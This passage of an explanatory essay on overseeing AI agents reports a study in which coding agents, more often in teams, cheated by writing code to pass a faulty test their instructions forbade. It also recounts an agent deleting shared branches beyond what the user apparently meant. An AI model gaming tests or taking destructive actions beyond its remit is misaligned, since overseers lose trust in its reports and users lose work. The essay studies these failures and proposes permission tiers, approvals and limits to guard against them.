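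Working in a team can also change how an agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents cheat more often in teams than alone. In the basic set-up, an agent had to write code, but one of the tests for checking it was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

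When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same line, 30 out of 68 cheated. A firm could therefore test an agent carefully, then add a line to its instructions that looks administrative, and lose much of the value of the test.

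The teams also shared a file that listed the code each member had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted or rejected. Every teammate would see a cheat that passed the tests marked as accepted.

These results show that an agent's good record when working alone is weak evidence of how a team of agents will behave. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did, and the others might then follow its example. A firm should therefore test the team as a new component and keep unreviewed work out of any record the agents share. Gaming a faulty test is a mild offence, however, and these results don't show that agents would turn to theft or sabotage as readily.

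Agents can also pass authority to each other. When one agent gives part of its job to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so everything it does can look authorised. Anthropic's automatic check therefore examines the task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still possible to tell whether the user asked for it. The second agent shouldn't receive more access than the first has, and it usually needs less.

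### Sorting permissions by reversibility and loss

The best way to divide decisions between people and automatic checks is probably by how much an action could cost and whether anyone could undo it:

| | Small possible loss | Large possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Allow and keep a log, as for edits to a draft | Allow after an automatic check, as for rewriting a program on a separate copy |
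| Hard to undo | Standing permission with a limit on the total, as for routine purchases | A person approves each action, as for large payments or deleting live data |

A few actions should stay out of the agent's reach, such as changing its own permissions. If nobody answers a request that falls in the bottom right cell, the agent doesn't act. A good record can justify raising the limits on small losses, but it should move an action out of that cell only if the record comes from actions of the same kind and size.

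This arrangement would require people's input far less often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its API were irreversible, and many of those would be small. An AI model made the estimate by looking at actions one at a time, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps.

Anyone who claims that an action is easy to undo should have to show it. In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent deleted branches from the shared copy, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. If the agent had first saved the branches somewhere it couldn't delete them, and someone had tested restoring them, the action would have moved to the top row.

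The hardest cases are those in which doing nothing is also costly. Suppose an agent guarding an online shop's payment system detects a possible intruder at 3 a.m., and 30% of such alarms are correct. A real intruder would cause a loss of $1 million by morning, while closing the shop until staff arrive at 7 would cost $80,000 in sales. Because that loss would be large and irrecoverable, the agent asks for approval, but everyone is asleep. Under the rule for that cell, the agent waits, which is the wrong choice because waiting has an expected loss of $300,000, compared with $80,000 for closing the shop.

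The firm can fix this by deciding in advance, while people are awake, what the agent may do. It could let the agent disconnect the payment system for 30 minutes and call an engineer. That costs $10,000, so it is worthwhile even if only slightly more than 1% of alarms are real, provided the engineer can respond in time. If nobody answers, the firm's instructions should let the agent keep the system disconnected, because at these odds disconnecting it until morning still costs much less than waiting.

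An attacker who learned of this permission could set off false alarms to shut the shop, and eight false alarms would cost as much as closing until morning. The firm should therefore limit how many times the agent can use the permission in one night, and pay a second engineer to be on call for when the agent reaches the limit.
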